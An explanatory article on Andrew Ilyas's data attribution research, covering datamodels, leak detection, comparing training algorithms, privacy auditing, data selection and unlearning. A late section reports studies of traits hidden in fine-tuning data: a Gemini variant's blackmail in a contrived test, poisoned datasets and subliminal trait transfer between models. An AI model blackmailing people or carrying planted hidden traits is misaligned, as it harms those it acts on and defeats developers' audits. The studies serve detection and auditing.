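# Andrew Ilyas on what data attribution offers for understanding and auditing AI models

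## How Ilyas proposes to predict a model's behaviour from its training data

Machine learning models learn most of their behaviour from the examples in a training dataset, and nobody writes their answers in advance. Data attribution is the study of how training data shapes a model's behaviour. A researcher might ask which training photographs led an image classifier to label a new picture "ship", or what label it would have given without those photographs.

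Andrew Ilyas is a computer scientist who works on such questions. He studied at MIT from his undergraduate years through his doctorate, then joined Stanford as a fellow in autumn 2024, according to the Stanford Department of Statistics' *A new Stein Fellow for 2024*. He is now a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, according to *Andrew Ilyas*, a profile on the site of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Wikipedia's *Draft:Andrew Ilyas*, a weaker source that an editor declined in April 2026, lists him more specifically as an assistant professor in the Software and Societal Systems Department.

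Ilyas says he wants "predictability" from AI. On the Future of Life Institute profile, he writes that models are mostly unpredictable and that people have trouble anticipating their failures and harms "until it's too late". In the abstract of his doctoral defence, *From Data, to Models, and Back* (August 2024), he set a more concrete standard, which is that developers should know when their models will work, when they will fail, and why. A mediocre model can meet this standard, and even a very accurate one can miss it if its rare errors come as a surprise.

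### The pipeline and the black box

Ilyas treats a model as the product of a pipeline. The way people collect data determines what ends up in the dataset, and a learning algorithm turns that dataset into a model. The model then goes into deployment, where it receives inputs that its developers did not choose. In a February 2024 talk at the University of Waterloo, Ilyas gave examples of what can go wrong: the dataset is inadequate for the task, the model has harmful biases, or real-world data changes or comes from an adversary.

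Ilyas argues that intuition is a poor guide to how the machine learning pipeline works. His case study is adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err. He therefore wants a precise account of what each stage of the pipeline contributes, especially the training data.

The term "learning algorithm" here covers everything that turns a dataset into a model, including the architecture, the settings and the random choices made along the way. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, treat training as a function that takes a dataset and returns a prediction on a chosen input, rather than tracing the process update by update. They then look for a much simpler function that gives roughly the same output. This technique, called surrogate modelling, is decades older than modern deep learning.

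### What attribution can be for

Two years later, Ilyas related this work to the wider field in *Data Attribution at Scale* (2024), notes he wrote with Kristian Georgiev, Logan Engstrom and Sung Min Park for a tutorial at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The notes sort attribution methods by purpose.

Predictive data attribution estimates how a model would behave if it had been trained on different data, without retraining it. Game-theoretic attribution is meant to divide the credit for a model's performance fairly among the training examples, for instance by using the Shapley value. Corroborative attribution identifies training data that supports or resembles an output. John Cherian gives generating citations as an example in his slides *Data Attribution*.

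*Data attribution in the wild*, the tutorial's fourth chapter, explains that the meaning of "importance" depends on the purpose of the attribution. In a linear predictive method, the importance of a training example is the effect of including it. In a Shapley method, it is a fair payoff. In a corroborative method, it may be just the distance between the training example and the input, which one can measure without using the model. So an encyclopaedia sentence may corroborate a chatbot's answer perfectly and still have a predictive importance near zero, because the chatbot would have given the same answer without training on it. The tutorial concentrates on prediction, as ICML's abstract of *Data Attribution at Scale* shows, and the 2022 method is predictive.

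### Building a datamodel

A datamodel is a function that takes a choice of training data and predicts the resulting model's output on one chosen input. Ilyas and his co-authors build one as follows.

1. Fix one input, such as a photograph from the test set.
2. Draw a random subset of the training set. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so a half-size subset holds 25,000.
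3. Train a new model from scratch on that subset, run it on the fixed input, and record one number that summarises the result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and set some of the results aside for checking. For half-size subsets of CIFAR-10 the researchers trained 300,000 models.
5. Fit a function that predicts the recorded number from the list of training examples in the subset.

One pool of models serves every input, since each model can produce a number for any photograph. Only the last step starts afresh. In this way the researchers fitted a datamodel for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and another for each of the 50,000 training images. (When the fixed input was itself a training image, they left out every model that had trained on it.)

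The function in step 5 takes as input only a string of 50,000 zeros and ones that marks which images were in the subset, not the images themselves. A datamodel therefore has no weight for an image outside the original training set, which makes the effect of removing data far easier to predict than the effect of adding new data.

For the function itself, Ilyas and colleagues chose the simplest candidate, a weighted sum. A linear datamodel has the form

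$$g(S') = \theta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} \theta_j \, \mathbf{1}[z_j \in S']$$

where $S'$ is the subset, $d$ is the number of training examples, and the bracket equals 1 if example $z_j$ is in the subset and 0 if it is not. Each example has one weight $\theta_j$, and $\theta_0$ is an intercept. To find the weights, the researchers minimise

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \bigl( g(S_i) - f(x; S_i) \bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |\theta_j|$$

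where $f(x; S_i)$ is the number they recorded for input $x$ after training on subset $S_i$, and $m$ is the number of models in the regression. The left-hand term is the average squared error. The right-hand term is a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero, on the reasoning that a prediction about one photograph probably does not depend on every training image. They tuned the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, separately for each input. It matters a great deal. Without the penalty, a regression on 300,000 models predicted the outcomes of new subsets worse than a regression on 10,000 models with a well-chosen one.

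They record the correct-class margin. A classifier gives every class a raw score, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest one. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the wrong classes. It is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong, and its size shows by how much.

The researchers used a heuristic to help choose the margin over other continuous measures, such as the loss or the model's confidence in the correct label. Recording 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one would have been simpler, but it would have discarded the model's confidence. If removing some training images took a model from an easy success to a narrow one, the record would still be 1, and the regression would not capture the change. Least-squares regression also handles yes-or-no outcomes badly.

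Consider a toy case with three training examples, where the intercept is 0.2 and the weights are 1.0, 0.4 and −0.9. Training on all three gives a predicted margin of 0.2 + 1.0 + 0.4 − 0.9 = 0.7, so the model should classify the input correctly. Removing the example with weight 1.0 lowers the margin to −0.3, so the model should now misclassify the input. Removing the example with weight −0.9 as well raises the margin to 0.6. These predictions are counterfactuals, statements about what the model would have done with other training data, and a linear datamodel computes them by addition. Removing any group of examples lowers the predicted margin by the sum of their weights.

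Such flips occur in real classifiers. For each of 300 random CIFAR-10 test images, Ilyas and his co-authors removed growing batches of the training images with the largest weights, retraining to find when the average margin fell below zero. For about half of the test images, they estimated that removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images would be enough, and for a fifth, fewer than 40. Further retraining confirmed the misclassification for more than 90% of the 300.

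However, a training example's weight depends on the size of the random subsets. For an ordinary photograph of a plane against a blue sky, subsets that contain nearly all the training data always include plenty of similar planes, so removing any one of them barely changes the margin. Each may then get a weight near zero even though the group as a whole matters a lot. Small subsets sometimes lack most of the group, and the regression can then divide the group's effect among its members. An odd photograph whose correct classification depends on a few training images requires large subsets, because small ones usually omit those few along with much else. Ilyas and his co-authors fitted datamodels at several subset sizes, from 10% to 75% of the data, and found that different sizes suited different counterfactuals.

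### Checking the predictions against retrained models

The researchers' evidence that a sum of weights can be useful for understanding deep learning came from retraining. They wrote that they had "very little justification" for expecting this beforehand, and they left open the question of why it works.

In the tutorial's third chapter, *Scaling to deep learning*, Ilyas and his three co-authors turn this kind of check into a standard measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). An evaluator draws new random subsets of the training set, trains a model on each, and records its output on the chosen input. The attribution method predicts the output for each subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. It is 1 if the predictions put the retrained models in the right order, and around 0 if the predicted order is unrelated to the true one. The worked code in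 the notes uses ten subsets of 25,000 images, but a proper evaluation takes about 100 models. The LDS can be used to evaluate any attribution method, including those that don't use regression, such as influence functions, a formula from statistics that estimates the effect of slightly changing one example's weight.

The score was introduced because less rigorous checks had misled people. Earlier methods often seemed right because they found training images that looked like the test image, but their predictions didn't match how retrained models behaved.

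The LDS checks only whether predictions are in the right order, so it can miss errors in their size. In the toy case, if every retrained model had a margin 1.0 higher than predicted, the score would still be perfect, but dropping the example with weight 1.0 would leave a margin of 0.7 and the model's classification would not flip. The LDS also averages over random subsets, whereas a person with a question about a model usually has a particular group of examples in mind. The authors acknowledge this second limitation. Their definition of predictive attribution covers all subsets, and they say that methods "aren't quite there yet".

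How well do datamodels do? In the 2022 paper, Ilyas and his co-authors found a near-perfect match on new random subsets and a somewhat weaker one after they removed chosen groups of images:

| Test | Dataset | Correlation (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|
| New random half-size subsets | CIFAR-10 | above 0.99 |
| Removal of chosen groups | CIFAR-10 | 0.96 |
| Removal of chosen groups | Functional Map of the World (satellite images) | 0.90 |

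The 0.99 correlation is high partly because of how it was calculated. Each "true" margin is an average over 100 models trained on the same subset, which removes most of the randomness of individual training runs, so a comparison with single runs would give a lower correlation. The calculation also pools thousands of test images. Some images are easy and some are hard whatever the subset, so a datamodel gets part of its correlation just from predicting which images are easy and which are hard. Ilyas and his co-authors do show the linear relation holding within individual images, which is reassuring, but they show only three. Computing the LDS separately for each input avoids the pooling.

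The removal tests are more demanding because the datamodels had trained on random subsets of one fixed size but had to predict the effect of deliberate cuts to the full dataset. For each test image, the researchers removed groups of 10 to 1,280 training images. They picked these by five rules, including the largest datamodel weights, the most negative ones, and closeness to the test image according to rival methods. The correlations of 0.96 and 0.90 in these tests are strong evidence that the weights reflect cause and effect, at least for image classifiers of this size and for cuts of up to a few per cent of the data. Ilyas and his co-authors did not expect the match to hold for every possible subset. They may have trained too few models to find the best linear function, and the best function may not be linear.

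### A learning algorithm, not one model

Two models trained on the same data with different random seeds can be about equally accurate overall but disagree on individual inputs. A datamodel averages over these disagreements to describe what a learning algorithm tends to produce from a given dataset. Ilyas and his co-authors stress that they study "model classes, not specific models".

In the toy case, where the datamodel predicted a margin of 0.7, one training run might give 1.5 and another −0.1. The second model gets the input wrong even though the datamodel forecast a correct answer, but this is consistent with the forecast because 0.7 was a prediction of the average across runs. The paper includes a measure of this variation. Even a predictor that knew the true average for every subset would miss individual runs by the amount they vary among themselves, so improving the regression cannot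 remove that error.

The average is the right quantity for a developer who has not yet trained a model, because the developer is choosing between datasets and the seed is still unknown. But when an auditor investigates an error in one deployed model, the error may come from the data or from a random choice that another run would have made differently, and a datamodel cannot separate the two for that model. The tutorial lists this "single model counterfactual" as an open problem, with a particular release of GPT-4 as the example, where outsiders and developers alike can observe only one training trajectory.

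## Finding errors, leaked test data and bias

In *Data attribution in the wild*, Ilyas and his co-authors show how attribution can help with debugging, using the example of a CIFAR-10 classifier that misclassifies a photograph of a plane at sunset. The developer ranks the training images by their importance to this prediction and looks at the top few, which immediately suggest that the model associates sunsets with boats. Looking through the whole training set would be slower and might not work at all, since models often learn from patterns that people don't notice.

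The authors caution that attribution does not itself explain a prediction. It gives the developer hypotheses, and the developer still has to state one precisely and test it. For the plane, they suggest editing the sunset out of the photograph to see whether the prediction changes. They report no result, so the link between sunsets and boats remains a good guess. The weights show which images matter but not which of their properties do, and a picture of a boat at sunset may also have a flat horizon and a dark silhouette.

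### Leaked images and brittle predictions

Train-test leakage is the presence of test examples, or near copies of them, in the training data. It inflates test scores because a model can do well on a picture it has practically seen before. Ilyas and colleagues noticed that the training images with the largest datamodel weights tend to look like the test image, so they used the weights to search for leaks. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they collected the ten training images with the largest weights. Nine workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site, then marked any that clearly came from the same scene as the test image. For about 10% of the test set, more than half of the workers marked the same training image as a match.

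This search would have missed leaks outside the ten candidates. The 10% figure also counts only leaked images and doesn't measure how much they raise a classifier's score. One could measure that by scoring the classifier separately on the other 90%.

Each satellite image in Functional Map of the World comes with geographic coordinates, so the researchers could check for leaked test images without relying on human judgement. They counted a test image as leaked if a training image lay within a chosen distance of it, then checked whether that training image had one of the ten largest datamodel weights for the test image. Datamodels consistently found more of these cases than the usual approach, which looks for training images that a pretrained neural network represents similarly. The dataset's curators had already removed duplicates, yet about 20% of test images still lay within a quarter of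 a mile of a training image.

Subset size matters here too. For one CIFAR-10 test image, a datamodel fitted on subsets containing 10% of the training data gave its largest weights to near-duplicates of the image, but one fitted on 50% subsets missed them. An auditor who fits datamodels at only one subset size may overlook some leaks.

The removal experiment from the previous section was also an audit of how brittle predictions are. Ilyas and his co-authors define the "data support" of a test image as the smallest set of training examples whose removal makes retrained models misclassify it on average. Finding this set exactly would mean training on every possible subset. A linear datamodel makes the search much easier because, for any number of removals, dropping the images with the largest weights gives the lowest predicted margin.

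The estimate of 250 removals or fewer for half of the test images includes a 20% safety margin. The paper's introduction gives a figure of fewer than 200. Flipping the model's predictions on a fifth of the test images took 40 removals per image with datamodels and more than 600 with the best alternative ranking of the training images. All of these figures are upper bounds, because a smaller, untested set might also work.

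Mislabelling training images is even more effective than removing them. For half of the test set, mislabelling 35 chosen training images was enough to flip the prediction. If removing a few images flips a prediction, the correct prediction depended on those images. Wrong labels can flip a prediction even when plenty of good examples remain, because they teach the model something false. The removal figure is therefore more relevant to an auditor who wants to know what a correct prediction depends on, and the mislabelling figure is more relevant to sabotage.

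In an August 2024 interview on Machine Learning Street Talk, Ilyas said that these early uses now look "slightly more toy". That is a fair description, since CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny and the researchers could train one of their classifiers in 17 seconds on a single GPU. The audits show that the weights can expose real faults in a dataset, but under conditions where retraining takes very little compute.

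### Comparing two ways of training

A developer often has to choose between two learning algorithms, for example with and without some extra processing of the images. Accuracy is a limited guide, since two algorithms can score about the same but have quite different biases. *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022), which Ilyas co-wrote, uses datamodels to find such differences without anyone having to guess them in advance.

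The method can directly compare two algorithms' datamodels for the same test image because each weight corresponds to a specific training image. If both algorithms use the same training set, the weight in position 500 refers to training image 500 in both datamodels. The internal representations of two neural networks have no shared coordinates, so they can't be compared directly in this way.

For each test image, the researchers fit one datamodel per algorithm and scale each list of weights to length one. They then subtract from the first list whatever it has in common with the second:

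$$\theta^{(1 \setminus 2)} = \theta^{(1)} - \mathrm{proj}_{\theta^{(2)}}\bigl(\theta^{(1)}\bigr)$$

Suppose the training set has only two images, a spider on a leaf and a spider on a web. For some test image, algorithm 1 gives them weights (0.6, 0.8) and algorithm 2 gives them (1, 0). Projecting algorithm 1's weights onto algorithm 2's gives (0.6, 0), and subtracting this from algorithm 1's weights leaves (0, 0.8). Algorithm 1 therefore differs from algorithm 2 in relying on the spider on the web.

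Real datasets have thousands of these leftover lists. To extract the main patterns, the researchers use principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. For each pattern, they pull out the test images that fit it best, and a person looks at these images and guesses what they share.

The guess is only a hypothesis, as with the sunset, but here Shah and colleagues test it. They add the suspected feature to ordinary test images and measure how much this changes the confidence that each algorithm's models assign to the suspected label. An edit counts as evidence if it has a large effect on one set of models and little on the other. They also require the feature to be meaningful and to occur naturally in the data, because otherwise invisible noise designed to fool one set of models could pass the test.

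They ran three case studies:

- Data augmentation, which here means randomly cropping and flipping the training images. The researchers compared classifiers of animal photographs trained with it (89% accuracy) and without it (81%).
- Pre-training on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, before learning to tell land birds from water birds. Accuracy was 89.1% with pre-training and 63.9% without.
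- The noise in the training process, which depends on the learning rate and on how many images the algorithm processes at once. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 93% with high noise and 89% with low noise.

Each study produced two suspected biases, and the edits supported all six:

| Feature added | Label | Change in confidence, more sensitive models | Change in confidence, other models |
|---|---|---|---|
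| Spider web | Spider | +11% (with augmentation) | +1% |
| Yellow polka dots | Salamander | +14% (with augmentation) | +2% |
| Yellow square | Land bird | +12% (no pre-training) | −4% |
| Human face | Land bird | +4% (with pre-training) | −1% |
| Black-and-white patch | Dog | +14% (low noise) | +9% |
| High-contrast rectangles | Truck | +7% (low noise) | +2% |

The exact effect sizes are a little uncertain. The table uses numbers from the paper's detailed results where available, and the two negative values come from its introduction. The spider web figure is 15% in the introduction but 13% in a figure caption. The effects also grow with the strength of the edit, so the contrast between the two columns matters more than any single value. By that contrast, the dog result is the weakest, since both sets of models respond to the patch.

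The bird study is the most useful for a developer. Pre-training raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and removed a false association between yellow and land birds, but it introduced another between human faces and land birds. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the new association.

ModelDiff also found similar patterns when the researchers restricted it to test images on which the two algorithms gave the same prediction, even though a list of disagreements would be empty for those images. However, the subtraction removes whatever the algorithms share, so it would not reveal an association between sunsets and boats that both had learned in the same way.

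### Planted examples as a test of privacy

Another kind of audit looks at whether a model gives away who was in its training data. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee against this, and like a datamodel it concerns a counterfactual. A learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set of outcomes $O$,

$$P(\mathcal{A}(D) \in O) \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P(\mathcal{A}(D') \in O) + \delta$$

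A small $\varepsilon$ means that one person's data can hardly affect the result. The standard private training method limits how much each example can influence each update and adds random noise. A proof then gives an upper bound on $\varepsilon$. The true leakage may be lower than this bound, or higher if the code has a bug, so auditors try to find a lower bound by experiment.

They do this with canaries, which are examples planted in the training data. An auditor might prepare 1,000 canaries and add a random half to the training set. After training, the auditor pairs each included canary with an excluded one and guesses that the one with the lower loss was included, because a model usually has a lower loss on examples it has trained on. The more often the guesses are right, the higher the lower bound on $\varepsilon$.

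Auditors have typically used ordinary or mislabelled training images as canaries. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, Boglioni, Liu, Ilyas and a colleague (2025) design better ones. A model memorises a good canary if it trains on it and gets it wrong if it doesn't. The researchers therefore change the canaries' pixels to minimise the loss on canaries included in training minus the loss on those left out. This requires a metagradient, a gradient taken through the whole training run, which shows how a small change to a training pixel would alter the final model. After each step they train again with a new random half of the canaries included, so that the canaries don't depend on one particular run.

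They optimised the canaries on a small, non-private network and then used them to audit a larger one with private training. On CIFAR-10, with a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 8$, the lower bound rose from 0.41 with random training images to 0.73 with the optimised canaries. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the lower bound for a network first trained on public data was 1.48 with the optimised canaries and 0.40 with mislabelled images.

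These are real gains, but most of the gap remains. Ignoring the tiny $\delta$, $\varepsilon = 8$ allows changing one example to alter the probability of an outcome by a factor of almost 3,000, while 0.73 corresponds to a factor of about two. The audit cannot show whether the training is much more private than its guarantee or the test is still too weak. At the strictest setting, $\varepsilon = 1$, the new canaries were not consistently better than the old ones. A reviewer suggested a simpler method, finding images with the largest gradients, which did better on CIFAR-10 and worse on two simpler datasets.

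### Reasoning or copying

When a chatbot solves a logic puzzle, it may have worked through the steps, or it may have reproduced the structure of a puzzle from its training data with new names and numbers. The two can produce identical text. In 2024 Ilyas argued that telling reasoning from this sort of abstract copying requires knowing where in the data the answer comes from. Searching the training data for matching phrases would catch a verbatim copy but could easily miss a borrowed structure.

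This is a strong argument against judging from outputs alone, but knowing the source may not settle the question either. If an answer turned out to depend on 200 worked puzzles of the same form, one person might call that copying a template and another might call it learning a method from examples, as students do. There would be stronger evidence against copying if the model could still solve the puzzle after training without any puzzles of that form. But retraining a large language model to check is expensive, and in 2024 Ilyas and his co-authors considered existing attribution methods too inaccurate to rely on at that scale.

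### Traits that no single document shows

The sunset example works because a person shown the right training images can recognise what they have in common. In 2026, researchers studying language models documented cases where this fails.

In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further on example responses, often written by another "teacher" model. They examined three unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini fine-tuned only in this way: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. They found that filtering out the responses that display a trait often works surprisingly poorly as a remedy.

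They traced the date confusion and the blackmail largely to the teacher, which mattered less for negative emotion. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed the first two traits, while dropping the prompts altogether did not. This may be because the rest of the data still carries the trait, and the new responses train the model out of it. The difference is a problem for any audit based on removal. A linear datamodel predicts the effect of leaving examples out, so it could give these prompts weights near zero even though rewriting the responses would make a large difference.

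In *GhostBusters*, published that November, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) described the difficulty in terms of attribution. When a behaviour is obvious in the training documents, an auditor can ask a language model to judge them. This is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the whole dataset. To study the hard case, the researchers used datasets from earlier work called Phantom Transfer, which include both poisoned and clean responses from a teacher model, so they knew which trait an audit should find. Their method, GradDiff, could identify the planted trait without supervision, which matters because a real auditor may not know what to look for. However, this is a proxy task, and a trait planted on purpose may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

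In the extreme case, the data has no visible connection to the trait. Researchers call this subliminal learning. For example, a student model can pick up a teacher model's preference for owls by training on the teacher's outputs, even when those outputs have nothing to do with owls. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the two open models studied, the trait is carried by a single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activations. If that is right, the trait is a small shift in the model's internal state, and an auditor would not find it by reading the documents more carefully.

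Attribution can sometimes still pick out the relevant data. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned language models without a teacher, on lists of uniformly random numbers. They estimated how much training on each number pushed the model towards naming a certain animal, such as the elephant, as its favourite. They then trained the original model again on the same lists, but used these estimates to exclude some of the numbers from the loss, which changed the animal the model named.

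The result is preliminary, and the researchers are unsure why it works, but it shows that an influence estimate can be useful even when the data means nothing to a human reader. Unlike the sunset example, it doesn't give the reader a hypothesis, since knowing that 713 favours elephants explains very little. The effective numbers also varied between models, and even between random seeds and data orders for the same training recipe. A datamodel averages over seeds, so it might well miss them. An auditor of one deployed model would need estimates for that training run.

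Auditors can also compare a model before and after fine-tuning, without using the training examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning on a narrow subject strongly biases a language model's activations, and that simple tools can identify the subject. ModelDiff also looks for differences between models, but it needs many training runs for each algorithm and describes what those runs have in common. Comparing activations works on individual models and can reveal what the added data was about, but not which examples a developer should remove or rewrite.

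## Choosing, valuing and crediting training data

In the August 2024 interview, Ilyas was most excited about developers deciding what a model should do and then looking for the training data that would make it do that. Debugging works in the opposite direction, from a trained model back to its data.

### Optimising over the training set

A developer can test a training set by training a model on it, but cannot test every possible set this way, since even a pool of 100 documents has more than $10^{29}$ subsets of 50. In *Data attribution in the wild*, Ilyas and his co-authors avoid this search by first writing the developer's goal in terms of the outputs of a model trained on a set $S$. They then replace those outputs with an attribution method's predictions and choose $S$ to optimise the goal.

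To select a dataset, the developer wants the $m$ examples from a pool $U$ that give the lowest average loss on a target task:

$$S^* = \arg\min_{S \subset U,\ |S| = m} \ \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i; \theta(S))$$

Here $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are examples of the target task, $\theta(S)$ is the model that results from training on $S$, and $\ell$ is its loss. The second step puts a datamodel's prediction $\hat{f}_{z_i}(S)$ in place of the true loss:

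$$\hat{S}^* = \arg\min_{S \subset U,\ |S| = m} \ \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{f}_{z_i}(S)$$

With linear datamodels, this is easy to solve. The developer averages each training example's weight over the target examples and keeps the $m$ examples with the lowest averages, because the datamodel predicts loss and lower loss is better. If documents A, B and C have average weights of −0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, the best pair is A and B.

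In *DsDm*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) applied the recipe to language models. Ilyas did not work on this paper, though Engstrom is one of his co-authors on the tutorial. The three researchers used C4, a standard web scrape, as the pool and split it into about 217 million pieces. They estimated the weights on four small models of 125 million parameters, using TRAK, which needs much less compute than regression on thousands of retrained models. Their targets were a passage completion task, a reading comprehension task and a set of Jeopardy questions.

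They then trained larger models on the selected text and tested them on 15 benchmarks. A 1.3-billion-parameter model did as well on average as a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on random text with twice the compute. Standard methods that select text resembling "high quality" sources such as Wikipedia did no better than random selection. A human editor would probably reject some of the text chosen using datamodels, such as an advertisement for leather sofas and a garbled dictionary entry, both chosen for reading comprehension.

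The gains were uneven. Accuracy on one news comprehension benchmark rose from 7.5% to 15.6%, while accuracy on HellaSwag, a language understanding benchmark, fell from 44.9% to 42.3%. When the researchers targeted only passage completion, the models did worse on world knowledge than models trained on randomly selected text. The recipe optimises for the target tasks the developer chooses in the first step, so a poor choice can do harm even if the predictions are accurate. These models are very small by today's standards, and the doubling may not hold for current ones.

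Ilyas named robotics in the interview as another field for this approach, and he co-supervised a test of it the following year. Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025), in *DataMIL*, select data for imitation learning, in which a robot learns to perform a task from recorded demonstrations. The goal is to raise the robot's success rate, but measuring that for every candidate dataset would take far too many physical trials, so they use the model's loss on a few held-out demonstrations as a substitute. In four simulated tasks where they compared the two measures, selecting data with the substitute led to only slightly lower success.

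They tested their method on 50 tasks in MetaWorld, a robot simulator, using a pool that mixed expert demonstrations with much clumsier attempts. For each task they kept the best 10% of the pool, and they beat the strongest rival method by 10% on average. In a pick-and-place task with a wall in the way, the robot trained on the selected data succeeded seven times as often as one trained on the whole pool. Their method also had the highest success rates in tests with real robots, including one of a type absent from the pool.

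The advantage depends on keeping only a small share of the pool. On five tasks in another simulator, rival methods roughly caught up once the researchers kept 20% or more, since by then every method had picked up most of the useful data. Estimating the datamodels also takes several times as much compute as training on the whole pool, even with metagradients in place of repeated retraining, so for now the method produces a better robot but doesn't save compute.

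### Removing the effect of some data

The same substitution applies to machine unlearning, which aims to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen a "forget set" $F$. For example, a person might want their private photographs removed from a model. Retraining without $F$ works but takes a lot of compute. Many methods that use less compute raise the model's loss on $F$, but it is hard to know when to stop, because a properly retrained model might still do well on some of those examples.

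Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, which Ilyas co-wrote, use datamodels to set the stopping point. For an input $x$, they take the current output and subtract the weights of the forgotten examples:

$$h(x) = f_x(\theta) - \sum_{i \in F} \beta_i(x)$$

They then fine-tune the model until its outputs match $h(x)$ on the forget set and on a small sample of the remaining data. On CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, the resulting models came close to fully retrained ones and used a small fraction of the compute. An idealised version, which used a retrained model's true outputs as targets, took less than 5% of the compute of retraining.

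These compute figures exclude the datamodels, which required retraining the model thousands of times. The researchers treat that as a one-time step whose compute can be spread over many deletion requests. Unlearning still worked, though less well, when they used TRAK, which took about a thousandth of the compute. In every case, some outputs on the remaining data differed from those of a retrained model, so a deletion can have small side effects elsewhere.

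### Fair shares and identical images

Unlearning lets contributors withdraw their data, but many would rather have credit or payment. In the 2024 interview, Ilyas separated two questions that people tend to confuse. Shapley values measure what "fair share" of a prediction belongs to a given training example, while datamodels estimate how the prediction would change if the training data changed.

To define a Shapley value, one needs a utility function $U(S)$, which gives the performance of a model trained on $S$. For a dataset $D$ of $N$ examples, the value of example $z$ is

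$$\phi_z = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \binom{N-1}{k-1}^{-1} \sum_{\substack{S \subseteq D \setminus \{z\} \\ |S| = k-1}} \bigl[ U(S \cup \{z\}) - U(S) \bigr]$$

This is the same as adding the examples one at a time in a random order and averaging how much $U$ rises when $z$ is added.

The two questions can have different answers when a training set contains two identical images. Suppose a model answers a question correctly if it trained on at least one of them and incorrectly if it trained on neither, and that no other example affects the answer. Let $U$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

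- Removing one image changes nothing because the other is still there. Each image's leave-one-out effect is therefore 0.
- In a random order, each image has an even chance of arriving first. The first arrival raises $U$ from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each Shapley value is 1/2.
- For a linear datamodel, suppose each image enters each random subset independently with probability $p$. Including one image makes a difference only if the other is absent, which happens with probability $1 - p$. A regression with an intercept and no penalty gives each image that weight.

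If the owners were paid these amounts, the results would be as follows:

| Basis for payment | Each owner | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 1 |
| Datamodel weight, $p = 0.1$ | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Datamodel weight, $p = 0.5$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Datamodel weight, $p = 0.9$ | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Leave-one-out effects are a poor basis for payment here, since neither owner gets anything for a correct answer that depends on their images. Datamodel weights are not much better, because the payment depends on $p$, a technical setting unrelated to the owners. The weights' predictions are also inexact. At $p = 0.5$, the datamodel correctly predicts that removing both images lowers $U$ by 1, but it also predicts that removing one lowers $U$ by 0.5, when it actually leaves $U$ unchanged.

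Shapley values appeal to people who want to divide revenue because they always add up to the total and treat identical images equally. But they are easy to exploit. If one person uploads three copies of someone else's image, each of the four images has a value of 1/4, and the copier collects three quarters of the money. A payment scheme would need some other way to establish who made the original.

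If a developer already has the first image and is deciding whether to buy the second, the leave-one-out value of zero is correct, because the second image would add nothing. Prediction is suited to deciding what data to buy or train on, and Shapley values to dividing credit for a result that already exists. Nearly all of Ilyas's work is on prediction, and he does not appear to have proposed a scheme for paying contributors.

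### Credit for one particular model

Computing Shapley values by retraining is even less practical than fitting datamodels by regression. Both methods also describe an average over training runs, which is a limitation because a contributor seeking a share of one company's revenue presumably cares about the specific model that the company sells.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, try to compute credit for that one model while it trains. A model learns through many small updates, each based on a batch of training examples. Their method, In-Run Data Shapley, divides the credit for each update among the examples in the batch and then adds up each example's credit over the whole run. In the simplest version, the credit for example $z$ is approximately

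$$\phi_z \approx \sum_{t:\, z \in \mathcal{B}_t} \eta_t \; g_t(z) \cdot g_t(v)$$

where $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the batch at step $t$, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $v$ is the text whose loss the researchers want to explain. The gradient $g_t(z)$ is the direction in which a change to the model's parameters at step $t$ would raise the loss on $z$ fastest, and $g_t(v)$ is the same for $v$. Their dot product is positive if learning from $z$ also lowers the loss on $v$. This version adds almost nothing to the training time.

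A second version takes about twice as long as ordinary training and accounts for interactions between examples in the same batch, so similar examples share credit. Two copies of an example in different batches may still receive different amounts of credit, because the model has less to learn from the second. The owners' pay would then depend partly on how the developer shuffled the data.

The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 small, an early language model, which they trained on a text collection called the Pile. In one test, they took a Wikipedia passage about a musician from the training data and had GPT-4 write texts that resembled it to varying degrees. They then ranked about 320,000 training passages by their credit for each new text. For a story that shared only the topic, the second version of the method ranked the original passage about 142nd on average, while a search based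 on shared words ranked it around 20,917th.

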